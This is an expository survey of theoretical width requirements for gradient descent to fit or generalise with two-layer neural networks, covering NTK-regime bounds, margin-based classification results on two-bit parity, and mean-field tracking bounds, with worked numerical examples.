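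Gradient descent does not seem to find networks that fit n points with far fewer than n parameters. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi trained networks on random labels for 100 random points, varying the width m and the input dimension d up to 25, with ten runs at each size. Training began to succeed close to the curve md = n, and the match was tighter with 200 points. Larger networks show a similar pattern. *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization* (Bombari, Amani and Mondelli, 2023) cites experiments in which about 20 weights per image were enough to fit random labels, with about a million weights for 50,000 images and 24 million for 1.2 million images.

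### From n⁶ neurons to n² weights

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi proved that gradient descent fits any labels once the square root of the number of weights exceeds n by a suitable factor. Their activation is smooth, with bounded first and second derivatives, and only the incoming weights train. The inputs have length one. If they also spread evenly over the d directions, the condition is

md ≥ C n²/λ₀², or m ≥ C n²/(dλ₀²).

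Oymak and Soltanolkotabi treat all the weights as one long vector and track the matrix J, whereas the n⁶ proof tracks individual neurons and kernel entries. The smallest singular value of J is the square root of the kernel's smallest eigenvalue, so under NTK scaling it starts near √λ₀. The proof has to show that it stays above zero during training.

The distance the weights travel is easiest to bound for gradient flow. The weight vector moves at speed ‖Jᵀr‖, where r is the residual, while the residual's length shrinks at rate ‖Jᵀr‖²/‖r‖. The residual's length therefore falls by ‖Jᵀr‖/‖r‖ per unit of distance, which is at least the smallest singular value of J. With labels of order one, the residual starts with length about √n, so the path has length at most about √(n/λ₀). Combining separate bounds for the m neurons would give the looser bound n/λ₀.

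Next, moving the weights by a total distance s changes J by at most a constant times

(1/√m) ‖X‖ s,

where X is the matrix of inputs and ‖X‖ is its operator norm. If all the inputs pointed the same way, ‖X‖ would be √n. If they spread evenly over d directions, it is only about √(n/d), and this is how the input dimension comes to help. The change in J must stay below √λ₀, so

(1/√m) × √(n/d) × √(n/λ₀) < √λ₀,

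which rearranges to md > n²/λ₀².

Three steps reduce the width required by Zhu's drift condition for tanh, m > Cn⁴/λ₀⁴. The shorter path reduces the bound on √m by a factor of √(n/λ₀). Working with J instead of the kernel reduces it by the same factor again, because a change in the kernel is roughly a change in J multiplied by J. The spread of the inputs reduces it by a further factor of √d. Multiplying these factors and squaring the result gives a total reduction in width of n²d/λ₀².

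This argument gives a weaker result for ReLU, because the jumps in its slope let J change much more over the same distance. The proof therefore allows a distance smaller by a further factor of n/(dλ₀), and the required width rises to n⁴/(d³λ₀⁴).

### Training both layers

Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues (2021) reduced the required width to about n^(3/2)/d in *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks*. Both layers are trained, starting from independent Gaussian weights. The activation is again smooth, such as GELU, and the inputs have length one and are well spread.

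The improvement comes from how Song and colleagues scale the outgoing weights. They start these weights small, at about 1/√(md) if the incoming weights are of order one, instead of dividing the output by √m. The derivative of the output with respect to an outgoing weight is that neuron's activation, which is of order one. Each example has m of these derivatives, so the smallest singular value of the gradient matrix is about √m, up from √λ₀. The matrix still changes by at most about √(n/d) per unit of distance.

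The initial outputs are about 1/√d, which gives a residual of length √(n/d). Song and colleagues bound the path by this length divided by √m, times the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value, which is about √n. The change in the gradient matrix must stay below √m:

√(n/d) × √n × √(n/d)/√m < √m, or m > n^(3/2)/d.

The two factors of √m combine, so this time no squaring magnifies the loose factors.

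The factor √n in the path bound looks avoidable, because the argument about the reduction per unit of distance applies here too, at least for gradient flow. Without that factor, the comparison would only require m > n/d. The theorem would still not reach the counting limit, because the proof gets its singular value from the activations alone. These form an m × n matrix, which can have rank n only if m is at least n. The formula n^(3/2)/d therefore cannot be used when d is larger than √n, since it would give a width below n.

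There is another reason to treat a width of n as a natural barrier. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi show that with about n log² n neurons, under a mild condition on the data, one can fit any labels by least squares on the outgoing weights, leaving the incoming weights at their random starting values. So a network as wide as Song and colleagues require hardly needs to train its first layer to fit the data. The same is true at the n²/d bound, which is larger than n whenever there are more examples than input dimensions.

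Song and colleagues also assume that the squared labels sum to at most one, so a typical label is no larger than 1/√n. With labels of order one, the residual starts at √n and the same calculation gives n^(3/2)/√d. Dividing the labels by √n meets the condition, but this is equivalent to multiplying the network's output by √n, which makes training lazier.

### A good kernel at the start is much cheaper

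As with Zhu's two width conditions, the kernel's drift during training makes these widths so large. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's proof needs only about (n/d) log n neurons, ignoring λ₀, to make the kernel well-conditioned at initialisation, which matches the counting limit up to a logarithm.

Montanari and Zhong worked out the smallest eigenvalue for inputs uniform on a sphere, with only the incoming weights contributing to the kernel. The activation can be ReLU or almost any other function that is not a low-degree polynomial. The sample size n can grow like any fixed power of d, as long as it is not close to d², d³ and so on. Once md is larger than n by a factor that is a power of log(md), the smallest eigenvalue is close to a positive constant that depends on the activation and on which powers of d n lies between.

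For ReLU the constant is ¼, the variance of a fair coin flip, when n is well between d and d², and about 0.09 when n is between d² and d³. Neither value is small, since no lower bound on this kernel's eigenvalues could exceed ½. The eigenvalues stay this large because two random inputs in high dimension are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 1/√d. The kernel is a sum of powers of this cosine, and the high powers almost vanish for two different inputs but not for an input paired with itself. The high powers therefore add roughly a constant to the diagonal of the kernel matrix, which raises every eigenvalue.

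Does a good initial kernel mean that gradient descent will fit the labels? It depends on the output scale. Write the network again as (α/m) Σ φ, with α = √m for NTK scaling, and suppose that neurons start in cancelling pairs, as in Zhu's theorem. The smallest singular value of J is then α√(λ₀/m), and J changes by at most about (α/m)√(n/d) per unit of distance. Repeating the earlier comparison gives

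α > n/(λ₀√d).

For smooth activations, md must exceed n by a logarithmic factor for the kernel to be well conditioned at initialization, and α must exceed n/(λ₀√d) for it to stay well conditioned during training. The second condition does not depend on the width m. It becomes the n²/d width requirement only because NTK scaling ties α to √m.

If α is free, a network near the counting limit can satisfy both. Misiakiewicz and Montanari derive a similar condition, which compares the rate at which J changes to the distance the weights must move. They report that several papers prove that, under such conditions, the loss falls exponentially and the full network stays close to its linearisation, even on new inputs. So gradient flow can fit arbitrary labels with barely more than n weights, but only if the output is so sensitive to the weights that they hardly need to move. This is an extreme form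 of the lazy training described by Chizat and colleagues.

### Ten thousand examples in a hundred dimensions

Take n = 10,000 and d = 100. Ignoring constants, logarithms and λ₀, the scalings suggest the following sizes.

| Source of the width | Activation | Layers trained | Scaling | Neurons | Incoming weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | ReLU | incoming | n⁶ | 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | ReLU | incoming | n⁴/d³ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹² |
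| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | smooth | incoming | n²/d | 1,000,000 | 10⁸ |
| Song and colleagues | smooth | both | n^(3/2)/d | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Counting limit | any | incoming | n/d | 100 | 10,000 |

The widths span 22 orders of magnitude. A network with a million neurons is large but can be trained. Song and colleagues' width of 10,000 becomes 100,000 if the labels are of order one. A network with 100 neurons has NTK scaling at α = 10, but would need α of about 1,000 to meet the condition above.

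The factors left out of the table can be large. With the ReLU eigenvalues of ¼ and 0.09, the factor λ₀⁻⁴ would multiply the n⁶ width by about 250 or 15,000, respectively. Constants also matter near the bottom of the table, where Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's condition for a good initial kernel has a factor of 20 log n, which raises a width of 100 neurons to at least 18,000.

The example also has n exactly equal to d², a case that Montanari and Zhong's theorem excludes. The simplest form of Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's theorem doesn't apply either, because it bounds λ₀ using products of pairs of input coordinates. In 100 dimensions there are only 5,050 different products, too few to distinguish 10,000 examples in the way the proof requires. Their more general theorem uses λ₀ directly and still applies.

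### Test error near the counting limit

A network just wide enough to fit its training data predicts poorly. Montanari and Zhong computed the test error of the linearised ReLU network in 20 dimensions, with noisy labels. As they increased the number of weights md at a fixed sample size n, the error rose sharply near md = n and then fell quickly towards that of the infinite-width kernel.

Their theorem bounds the remaining gap by about

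τ² √(n/(md)),

up to logarithms, where τ² is the mean square of the target plus the variance of the noise. With 100 times as many weights as examples, the gap is about a tenth of τ². For the example above that means 10,000 neurons, as many as Song and colleagues require for fitting. The bound holds for any square-integrable target, with the same assumptions on the inputs and sample size as before.

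Montanari and Zhong show that when the number of examples n is well between d² and d³, the kernel predicts only about as well as a regularised polynomial of degree 2. In their experiment, a degree-4 term contributed a fifth of the target's variance, and the test error stayed well above zero at every width, even with 4,304 examples (about half of d³). With between d and d² examples, the kernel can learn only the linear part of a target.

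These results are for the linearised network, fitted with the smallest possible change in its weights. Gradient descent on the full network gives nearly the same predictions if α is large enough to keep the network close to its linearisation. Montanari and Zhong also trained a full two-layer network on a linear target, using a specific initialisation, and its test error agreed well with the kernel's.

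These results do not settle what the full network does under NTK scaling when the width is between n/d and n²/d. It may still fit the labels, as the experiments at md ≈ n suggest, but its weights may move far enough that the linear theory no longer describes the function it learns. That function could predict better or worse than the kernel. Song and colleagues trained two-layer networks of fixed width on labels from another network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Every initialisation they tried reached zero training error, but test error was lower when the outgoing weights started larger relative to the incoming ones. Their analysis associates small outgoing weights with lazy training, though they did not prove that larger ones prevent it.

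### Deeper networks and recent work

The number of weights between two hidden layers of a deep network is the product of their widths, so two layers of about √n neurons each have about n weights between them. Bombari and colleagues proved that the initial kernel is well conditioned at roughly this size, for smooth activations and a broad class of input distributions, provided that each layer is at most a constant factor wider than the one before. They also proved that gradient descent converges from an initialisation chosen for the purpose.

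The logarithmic factors in this result are large. The number of weights between the last two hidden layers must grow faster than n log⁸ n, and for n = 10,000 the factor log⁸ n is about 50 million. The result describes how the requirement grows with n and does not guarantee that a width of √10,000 = 100 is enough.

Newer convergence papers have mostly tried to remove other restrictions. *Global Convergence in Deep Networks via the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (Tsipory, Gaash and colleagues, 2026) adds random noise and a penalty on large weights to gradient flow. Its proof covers deep networks with smooth activations and does not confine the weights to a small neighbourhood of their starting values. The width must be at least about n²/λ₁², where λ₁ is the smallest eigenvalue of a kernel built from the first layer's outputs. For 10,000 examples that is 10⁸ neurons per layer, 100 times the n²/d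 figure. The expected loss falls only to a level that depends on the noise, although for shallow networks the paper also proves convergence to zero loss if the noise is eventually removed.

In *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, Wang (2026) shows that, from almost every starting point, gradient descent gets close to a point where the gradient is zero. The result does not require the very large widths of NTK analyses, and it covers architectures as complicated as transformers. It is weaker than a guarantee of fitting the labels, since the loss can be large where the gradient is small.

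None of these papers improves on a width of n²/d for a two-layer network with squared loss and NTK scaling. *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* (2025) still cites Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's 2019 theorem as the improvement on n⁶.

Experiments have repeatedly suggested that extra width matters little once a network has comfortably more weights than training examples. *A Theory on Flow Matching with Neural Networks* (2026), which studies a method for training generative models, tested networks 256 to 16,384 neurons wide on at most 500 examples in 5 to 20 dimensions. Even the narrowest had over a thousand weights. In all 630 runs, the training error shrank faster than the theoretical bound, at a rate that hardly depended on width.

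## Classification with a margin

The widths in the last two sections grow as a power of n because the results hold for every possible labelling, including pure noise. Most labels worth learning follow some rule, and a network that only has to learn the rule may need far fewer neurons. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, proved a result of this kind for classification, with a width that grows only as a power of log n.

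This section uses the ReLU network that Du and colleagues analysed, in which training changes only the incoming weights. The labels are now +1 or −1, and the network predicts the sign of f(x). Training minimises the average logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−y f(x))), which is small when f(x) has the right sign and is large in magnitude. Test error is the probability of predicting the wrong sign on a new example.

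### The margin of the infinite-width kernel

Suppose each neuron moves a little from its starting weights w, by a·v(w)/√m, where a is its outgoing sign and v is some rule that assigns to every w a vector of length at most one. To first order, and at infinite width, the output at x changes by

E[v(w)·x if w·x > 0, and 0 otherwise],

where the average is over Gaussian w. The data have margin γ if a single rule v pushes every example in the right direction by at least γ, so that y times this average is at least γ for every (x, y).

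Half the neurons are active on any input, so γ cannot exceed ½. If a linear classifier with a unit weight vector u satisfies y u·x ≥ γ₀ on all the data, then moving every neuron along u gives γ = γ₀/2. Ji and Telgarsky also show that a positive margin exists whenever no two inputs are parallel, the same condition that makes λ₀ positive.

Unlike λ₀, the margin γ depends on the labels. As the number of examples on the sphere grows, λ₀ falls towards zero whatever their labels, but γ need not fall if neighbouring examples have the same label.

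### Width, steps and examples

Write B = √(2 ln(4n/δ)) + ln(4/ε). Ji and Telgarsky prove that if

m ≥ 65,536 B²/γ⁸,

then with probability at least 1 − 3δ, gradient descent with any constant step size η ≤ 1 has an average training loss of at most ε over its first 32B²/(ηγ²ε) steps.

The width depends only logarithmically on the sample size n, the failure probability δ and the target error ε. With ε = δ = 0.01, going from a thousand examples to a million raises the width by 23%. But the constants are so large that even at γ = ½, the formula gives about 2 billion neurons for a thousand examples. At γ = 0.1, it gives 8 × 10¹⁴.

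With logistic loss, the number of steps grows like 1/ε, whereas with squared loss it grows only like log(1/ε). The logistic loss flattens out once an example is classified correctly, so the gradient shrinks as training succeeds.

The test error bounds require the margin to hold across the whole data distribution. Gradient descent then reaches test error ε with about 1/(γ⁴ε²) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Stochastic gradient descent, which uses one new example per step, needs only about 1/(γ²ε), though its guarantee is for the test error averaged over the steps. Extra width does not raise either number, because each neuron in a wider network moves less. The constants are again large, and at γ = ½ the main term in the gradient descent bound drops below 0.1 only at about 70 million examples.

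### One good classifier instead of a whole matrix

The earlier proofs had to keep every eigenvalue of an n × n matrix away from zero. Ji and Telgarsky need only one set of weights that classifies well and lies close to the start. Let U be the movement defined by the rule v, which has total length at most one, and let

W* = W(0) + λU, with λ = 4B/γ.

In the linearised network, moving the weights to W* shifts the output on every example toward its correct label by about λγ = 4B. This shift outweighs the random initial output and brings the logistic loss below ε/4.

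Let L(t) be the actual training loss at step t, and let L*(t) be the loss that W* would have in the linearisation around the current weights. The central inequality is

η L(t) ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² − ‖W(t+1) − W*‖² + 2η L*(t).

Each step brings the weights closer to W* whenever the training loss is more than twice L*(t). The weights start within λ of W*, and their distance from it cannot fall below zero, so summing over T steps bounds the average loss by λ²/(ηT) + ε/2. With T = 2λ²/(ηε), the bound equals ε.

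All this requires L*(t) to stay below ε/4 while neurons switch on and off, so the proof must again bound their movement. It uses an argument from the 1962 convergence proof for the perceptron, an early linear classifier. Every gradient step pushes the weights along U by at least ¾γ times the strength of the push. But the weights stay within √2 λ of W*, so they cannot travel further than (1 + √2)λ in that direction. The total strength of all the pushes is therefore at most 4λ/γ, and no neuron moves further than

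R = 4λ/(γ√m).

Earlier proofs bounded the same total with an extra factor of the square root of the number of steps, so the widths they required included a power of 1/ε.

The eighth power of 1/γ comes from the neurons that switch. At most a fraction of about R of the neurons switch on any one example. Each started within R of its boundary, so it contributed at most R/√m to the initial output. Together they can change the output by about √m R² = 16λ²/(γ²√m), which must be well below the push of λγ. So √m must be well above λ/γ³. Since λ is of order 1/γ, √m must be of order 1/γ⁴, and m of order 1/γ⁸.

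The proof requires one inequality to hold for each example, and using Hoeffding's inequality for all n examples introduces a factor of log n. The proof does not sum over the n² kernel entries.

### Fewer weights than examples

If γ is fixed and n is large enough, the network at this width has fewer weights than examples (md < n). With γ = ½ and d = 100, this requires about 3 × 10¹¹ examples. By the counting argument of the previous section, the linearised network then cannot fit some labels. The two results are compatible because the margin assumption excludes those labels. Similarly, a linear classifier with 100 weights can classify a trillion points correctly if a hyperplane separates them, but it cannot fit every labelling of them.

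The required width therefore depends on the assumed margin, and random labels make that margin small. If a rule v classifies every example with margin at least γ, its average margin is also at least γ. In the kernel's feature space, that average is at most the length of the vector (1/n) Σ yᵢφᵢ, where φᵢ is the feature vector of example i and has squared length ½. With random labels, the cross terms cancel on average, so the squared length of this vector is about 1/(2n). The margin is then at most of order 1/√n, and the width in the theorem is at least of order n⁴.

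The same paper's general lower bound on the margin is only γ ≥ λ₀/n, which gives an even larger width of n⁸/λ₀⁸. For noise, the margin theorem therefore does not improve on Song and Yang's width of n⁴/λ₀⁴.

### Two-bit parity with a fixed kernel

Two-bit parity, or XOR, is a standard test case between purely random labels and labels given by a linear rule. The input is a string of d random bits, and the label indicates whether two particular bits agree. The other d − 2 bits have no effect on the label, and no linear classifier can do better than chance.

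Ji and Telgarsky use a version rotated by 45 degrees. The first two coordinates are (1, 0) or (−1, 0) when the label is +1, and (0, 1) or (0, −1) when it is −1. The remaining coordinates are random signs. They then divide the whole vector by √(d − 1) so that every input has length one.

Moving each neuron along whichever of the first two axes has the larger initial weight gives a margin. The neuron moves by the sign of w₁ if that is the first axis, and by minus the sign of w₂ if it is the second. For an input that begins with (1, 0), neurons that moved along the second axis contribute nothing. An active neuron that moved along the first axis contributes 1/√(d − 1) if w₁ is positive and −1/√(d − 1) if w₁ is negative.

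These two groups nearly cancel, because the d − 2 irrelevant coordinates mostly determine which neurons are active. A neuron with positive w₁ is more likely to be active than its mirror image, but only by about 0.8w₁/√d. The margin is the product of the two small factors, so it is of order 1/d. Ji and Telgarsky prove that γ ≥ 1/(60d), and for large d their integral is about 0.23/d.

With γ = 1/(60d), the theorem requires a width of order d⁸. For d = 100, d⁸ is 10¹⁶, and the width with all constants included is around 10³⁷. Stochastic gradient descent needs about d²/ε examples, and gradient descent needs about d⁴/ε².

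Any classifier based on this kernel needs about d² examples, according to a lower bound by Wei and others that Ji and Telgarsky cite, so the d² in the sample size is unavoidable for this kernel. The required width is much less certain, with a gap between the lower bound of order √d and the upper bound of order d⁸. Ji and Telgarsky show that the linearised network can fail when m is below √(d − 2)/4, which is about 25 neurons for d = 10,000. In so narrow a network, there is an even chance that each neuron is active on either all or none of four inputs with the same irrelevant bits. The linearised network is then linear on those four inputs, and no linear function gives them all the right labels.

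### What newer margin bounds change

The earlier guarantee for gradient descent required more examples than the one for a single pass, which is odd because gradient descent uses each example many times. *Optimization and Generalization of Gradient Descent for Shallow ReLU Networks* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) removes this discrepancy. It proves that the test loss with n examples is at most about 1/(nγ²), so 1/(γ²ε) examples are enough to reach a test loss of ε, or d²/ε for parity.

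The improvement comes from treating two groups of neurons separately. Few neurons switch between active and inactive on a given input, and the limit on how far any single neuron moves controls their effect. The others behave almost linearly, so bounding the total distance from a reference classifier such as W* is enough to control them. The required width is still of order 1/γ⁸ for ReLU. For smooth activations, Lei and colleagues cite a convergence theorem that requires a width of about 1/γ⁴, because the width grows with the fourth power of the distance to the reference classifier.

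For networks with several hidden layers, *Optimal Rates for Generalization of Gradient Descent for Deep ReLU Classification* obtains the same 1/(nγ²) rate, multiplied by the sixth power of the depth. A width of order 1/γ⁸, times a power of the depth, is enough for low training error. The theorem on test error requires the width to be larger by a further factor of n³d, so polylogarithmic width has not yet been shown to be enough for this rate in deep networks.

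The same paper reports an experiment on the rotated parity data with two-layer networks of 128 neurons. The test loss was about 0.15d²/n, as the theory predicts. This is weak evidence for the rate because one of the two tests used d = 6, where there are only 64 possible inputs and a sample of 64 contains about 63% of them. The experiment does suggest that the d⁸ width, which is 1.7 million at d = 6 before any constants, is much larger than necessary.

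### Letting the neurons move

Telgarsky (2022), in *Feature selection with gradient descent on two-layer networks in low-rotation regimes*, reduced the required width from 1/γ⁸ to about 1/γ². Stochastic gradient descent trains both layers, and the definition of the margin now includes movement in both. The proof again uses a nearby classifier and the perceptron argument, but without the usual count of neurons that switch. It allows the weights to move a total distance of order √m, comparable to their initial length, whereas an NTK proof allows only a constant distance.

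For parity the margin is at least 1/(50d), so the width falls to about d². With d = 100, a test error of 0.1 and δ = 0.01, Telgarsky's explicit formulas give 10¹⁴ neurons and 6 × 10¹¹ examples. These numbers are still impractically large, but the width is 23 orders of magnitude smaller than before. The sample size stays at d²/ε, so letting the weights move further does not by itself reduce the number of examples needed.

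To use fewer examples, the network has to learn better features than its random initial ones. Four neurons, one pointing at each combination of the two relevant bits, classify every input correctly with a margin of 1/√(8d). A network that found this solution would need only d/ε examples, since the number needed scales as the inverse square of the margin.

Telgarsky proves that gradient flow reaches the globally maximal margin if the incoming weights can change in length but not in direction. Because the neurons cannot turn, some must already point in nearly the right directions at initialization, and random vectors in high dimension rarely do. The required width is therefore about (128d)^(d/2), which is more than 10³⁴ for d = 20. In a small experiment with d = 20, neurons turned less in a network of 256 neurons than in one of 16, which makes the restriction a little less artificial.

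*SGD Finds then Tunes Features in Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Glasgow, 2023) does not need this restriction. The network has ReLU activations and mean-field scaling, both layers train together from small initial weights, and each step uses a fresh batch of slightly more than d examples. For large d, any width from a power of log d up to a fixed power of d works, and the total number of examples is d times a power of log d.

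| Result for two-bit parity | Training | Width | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and Telgarsky | gradient descent, incoming weights | d⁸ | d⁴/ε² |
| Ji and Telgarsky | stochastic, incoming weights | d⁸ | d²/ε |
| Lei and colleagues | gradient descent, incoming weights | d⁸ | d²/ε |
| Telgarsky | stochastic, both layers | d² | d²/ε |
| Telgarsky | gradient flow, directions fixed | (128d)^(d/2) | d/ε |
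| Glasgow | stochastic in batches, both layers | power of log d | d × power of log d |

(The table leaves out constants, and logarithms except in the last row.)

The network in Glasgow's proof first finds the relevant bits and then balances its output over their four combinations. At the start the output is close to zero, so each neuron moves almost independently of the others. Let s be the part of a neuron's weights that points towards the inputs it ought to respond to. Two inputs that differ only in the sign of both relevant bits have the same label, and their pushes on s cancel unless the neuron is active on just one of them. The probability of that is proportional to s, so

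ds/dt ≈ 0.4s.

This is the same small imbalance that made the kernel margin poor. It stays at its initial size, of order 1/√d, under a fixed kernel, but when neurons move it grows faster as it gets larger, and s can catch up with the rest of the neuron's weights in a time of roughly 1.25 ln d.

By then, each of the four combinations has at least a tenth of the neurons pointing mainly at it. The rest do little harm, because training both layers gives the useful neurons a second advantage. A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights speed up each other's growth, so the useful neurons come to dominate the output. Glasgow notes that the proof would fail at this point if the outgoing weights were fixed.

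The minimum width in the last row of the table could be large, because the power of log d is unspecified. If it were 10, the minimum width at d = 100 would be about 4 million. The theorem shows that the test loss tends to zero as d grows, but it gives no rate in ε. It also relies on binary inputs, since Glasgow could not extend the second phase to Gaussian inputs.

Although the network has mean-field scaling, Glasgow could not get the result by comparing the network with its mean-field limit. The neurons need a time of order log d to leave their starting region, but the mean-field bounds available at that point held only for a time that does not grow with d.

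## Tracking the mean-field limit for a fixed time

A finite network starts close to its mean-field limit and drifts away from it as training goes on. Mei and colleagues bounded this drift in 2018 and sharpened the bound in 2019 with a different proof. Both bounds grow exponentially with the training time T, so the width needed to guarantee a small drift is practical only for short training times.

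The network uses mean-field scaling, and time is measured in units that make the mean-field equation independent of m. Stochastic gradient descent uses each example once, so the loss in this section is the expected squared error on new examples. The theorems assume fixed bounds on the activation, the labels and the initial outgoing weights, so they cover sigmoids but not ReLU. They also assume that the functions V and U from the mean-field loss have bounded, Lipschitz gradients. The argument starts with the simplest case, gradient flow with fixed outgoing weights, and adds finite steps later.

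### Pairing each neuron with an ideal one

The 2019 proof gives each neuron θᵢ an ideal partner θ̄ᵢ that starts with the same weights. They move according to

dθᵢ/dt = −∇V(θᵢ) − (1/m) Σⱼ ∇U(θᵢ, θⱼ),

dθ̄ᵢ/dt = −∇V(θ̄ᵢ) − ∫ ∇U(θ̄ᵢ, θ) ρₜ(dθ),

where ∇U is the gradient with respect to the first argument. The real neuron reacts to the m neurons of its own network, and the ideal one reacts to the infinite network. Since the distribution ρₜ is not random, the whole path of an ideal neuron depends only on where that neuron started. The starting points are independent, so the ideal neurons, unlike the real ones, remain independent at all later times.

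Let Δᵢ be the distance between neuron i and its partner. Their velocities differ partly because they are in different places, and this difference is at most proportional to Δᵢ. The other real neurons have also moved away from their partners, which adds a term proportional to the average of the Δⱼ. What remains is the sampling error,

(1/m) Σⱼ ∇U(θ̄ᵢ, θ̄ⱼ) − ∫ ∇U(θ̄ᵢ, θ) ρₜ(dθ).

This error would remain even if every neuron matched its partner exactly, because the m ideal neurons are only a sample from ρₜ.

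Apart from a small term for the neuron's interaction with itself, the sampling error is an average of m independent vectors with mean zero, so the cross terms vanish in its expected squared length. If each vector has length at most b, this expected squared length is at most b²/m, whatever the number of coordinates. With b = 1 and m = 10,000 neurons, the typical length of the error is at most 0.01.

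The proof needs the bound to hold for all m neurons at every time up to T. The neurons have bounded speed, so checking a fine grid of times is enough, and this increases the squared error by a factor of only about log(mT).

### The growth inequality

Let Δ(t) be the largest gap between any neuron and its partner up to time t, and let δ be the bound on the sampling error, about 1/√m. Write L/2 for the fastest rate at which a gap can grow. (L is a rate here, not the loss.) The comparison of velocities then becomes

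dΔ/dt ≤ (L/2) Δ + δ, with Δ(0) = 0.

The gap behaves like a debt. Sampling error adds to it at a steady rate δ, and everything already owed collects interest at the rate L/2. To solve the inequality, multiply both sides by e^(−Lt/2) and move the Δ term to the left:

d/dt (e^(−Lt/2) Δ) ≤ δ e^(−Lt/2).

Integrating from 0 to T gives the Grönwall bound

Δ(T) ≤ (2δ/L)(e^(LT/2) − 1).

Early errors contribute most to the bound because they have the most time to grow. With L = 1 and T = 10, the sampling error from the first tenth of training accounts for 40% of the bound.

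The function error is at most a constant times Δ(T)² plus (log m)/m, so

function error ≤ C e^(LT)/m,

up to the logarithm.

The published theorem bounds the difference in loss, which shrinks only like e^(LT/2)/√m. If the limit still has a residual r and the finite network's output differs from the limit's by g, the loss changes by 2E[rg] + E[g²]. The first term is linear in g and disappears when the limit has learned a noiseless target exactly. The function error is therefore the better quantity to track in the calculations below.

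### What the exponential costs

If L = 1 and we ignore the other constants and the logarithm, a function error of 0.01 requires a width of 100 e^T.

| Training time T | Neurons |
|---|---|
| 1 | 270 |
| 5 | 15,000 |
| 10 | 2 × 10⁶ |
| 20 | 5 × 10¹⁰ |
| 50 | 5 × 10²³ |

With L = 1, every additional 2.3 units of training time require ten times the width, as does making the function error ten times smaller. Dropping the constant C is fairly harmless, but L is in the exponent, so with L = 2 the width at T = 10 would already be 5 × 10¹⁰. L depends on the bounds for the activation, the labels and the gradients of V and U, but the theorems don't give its value, so they don't provide a number of neurons for any particular problem.

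The training time T usually depends on the problem too, particularly on the input dimension d. If T = c log d, then e^(LT) = d^(cL), which is polynomial in d. For c = 3 and d = 100, T is 13.8 and the required width is 10⁸ neurons. If T is a power of d, the width is exponential in that power, and T = d = 100 would require 3 × 10⁴⁵ neurons.

These comparisons can be misleading at small d. At d = 100, the width for T = √d is 2 × 10⁶, less than the 10⁸ for T = 3 log d. By d = 10,000 the order has reversed, with 3 × 10⁴⁵ neurons for T = √d and 10¹⁴ for T = 3 log d.

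The general convergence theorem in the 2018 paper covers gradient descent with added noise and a penalty on large weights. It guarantees a nearly optimal regularized loss after a time that does not depend on m, but Mei and colleagues expect that this time can be exponential in the number of weights per neuron. The required width is exponential in the time, so in that case it would be doubly exponential in the number of weights per neuron.

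### When the outgoing weights also train

If both layers train, the 2019 bound has T³ in the exponent instead of T. The loss never rises along the flow, so the residual stays bounded, and each outgoing weight grows at most linearly in time. The interaction between two neurons is proportional to the product of their outgoing weights. The rate at which gaps can grow may therefore increase like t², and integrating this rate up to time T gives the T³.

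At T = log 100 ≈ 4.6, with L = 1 and the same target error, the width goes from 10,000 neurons to about 10⁴⁴. The exponential of (log d)³ grows faster than any power of d, so the bound would not give a polynomial width for Glasgow's two-bit parity network even if it covered ReLU.

### The step size, and what "dimension-free" means

Stochastic gradient descent estimates the gradient from one example at a time. Each neuron has D = d + 1 weights, so if the noise in each coordinate is of order one, the noise vector has squared length about D. In a step of size ε, this noise moves the neuron a squared distance of about ε²D. Over T/ε steps, these random moves add up to a squared distance of about εDT, which the growth inequality again amplifies. Replacing the continuous flow with noiseless steps adds a smaller error, about ε in length before amplification.

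Leaving out constants, logarithms and the factor T, the two versions of the bound on the squared error are

2018: e^(LT) × D × max(1/m, ε),

2019: e^(LT) × (1/m + Dε).

The earlier proof requires the width m to be much larger than D. The later proof separates the error due to finite width from the error due to step size, so D multiplies only the step size. Mei and colleagues call this result dimension-free because the required width no longer depends explicitly on D.

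The number of examples needed still depends on the dimension d. For d = 100, T = 10 and L = 1, the second term is below 0.01 only if ε is below about 4.5 × 10⁻⁹. Training to T = 10 then takes more than 2 billion steps, each using a new example.

The required width can also depend on the dimension through L and T. A target that varies steeply in high dimension can make L large, and one that is hard to learn can make T large. In some problems, neither happens. In one example, the network must distinguish two Gaussian distributions with the same mean that differ only in their variance along a fixed fraction of the directions, which are not given in advance. Under the 2018 theorem, a number of neurons proportional to d is enough to get within any fixed distance of the lowest possible loss, and under the 2019 version a constant number is enough. Both use a number of examples proportional to d.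 Neither theorem specifies how the constant depends on the desired accuracy, because the proof does not establish how long the mean-field limit takes to reach that accuracy.

### Why the bound is pessimistic

The gap between a neuron and its partner can actually grow exponentially. In the parity problem, the useful part of a neuron's weights grows exponentially at first, and a small gap between the neuron and its partner grows at the same rate. By the time the neurons have learned the relevant bits, the gap has grown by a factor of √d and its square by a factor of d. Mei and colleagues do not expect the exponential to be removable in their general setting, because that setting includes unstable dynamics of this kind.

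The Grönwall bound uses a single rate L for every neuron at every moment, so L has to be the worst rate anywhere. In fact, a neuron and its partner separate only where the function Ψ that they are moving down has a ridge, and they come together in a valley. The 2018 paper proves that if all the neurons start close enough to a single point where Ψ curves upwards in every direction, and that point is a fixed point of the dynamics, their distance from it shrinks exponentially. The Grönwall bound would still grow exponentially in this case.

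Ignoring this can greatly inflate the widths in the table. If the function error grew at rate 1 for the first 5 units of time and then stopped growing, 15,000 neurons would be enough at T = 20, whereas the bound requires 5 × 10¹⁰. The proof also tracks the neuron with the largest gap, although the output depends on the average over neurons, so a single stray neuron hardly affects it.

In the 2018 paper's experiments, the mean-field equation closely predicted the loss curve of a network with only 800 neurons and 320 input dimensions, including long flat stretches before the loss fell. With a non-monotone activation, the same network ended at a low or a high loss depending on the size of its initial weights, and the equation correctly predicted both outcomes. These problems are artificial and highly symmetric, so the results don't show that 800 neurons are enough in general.

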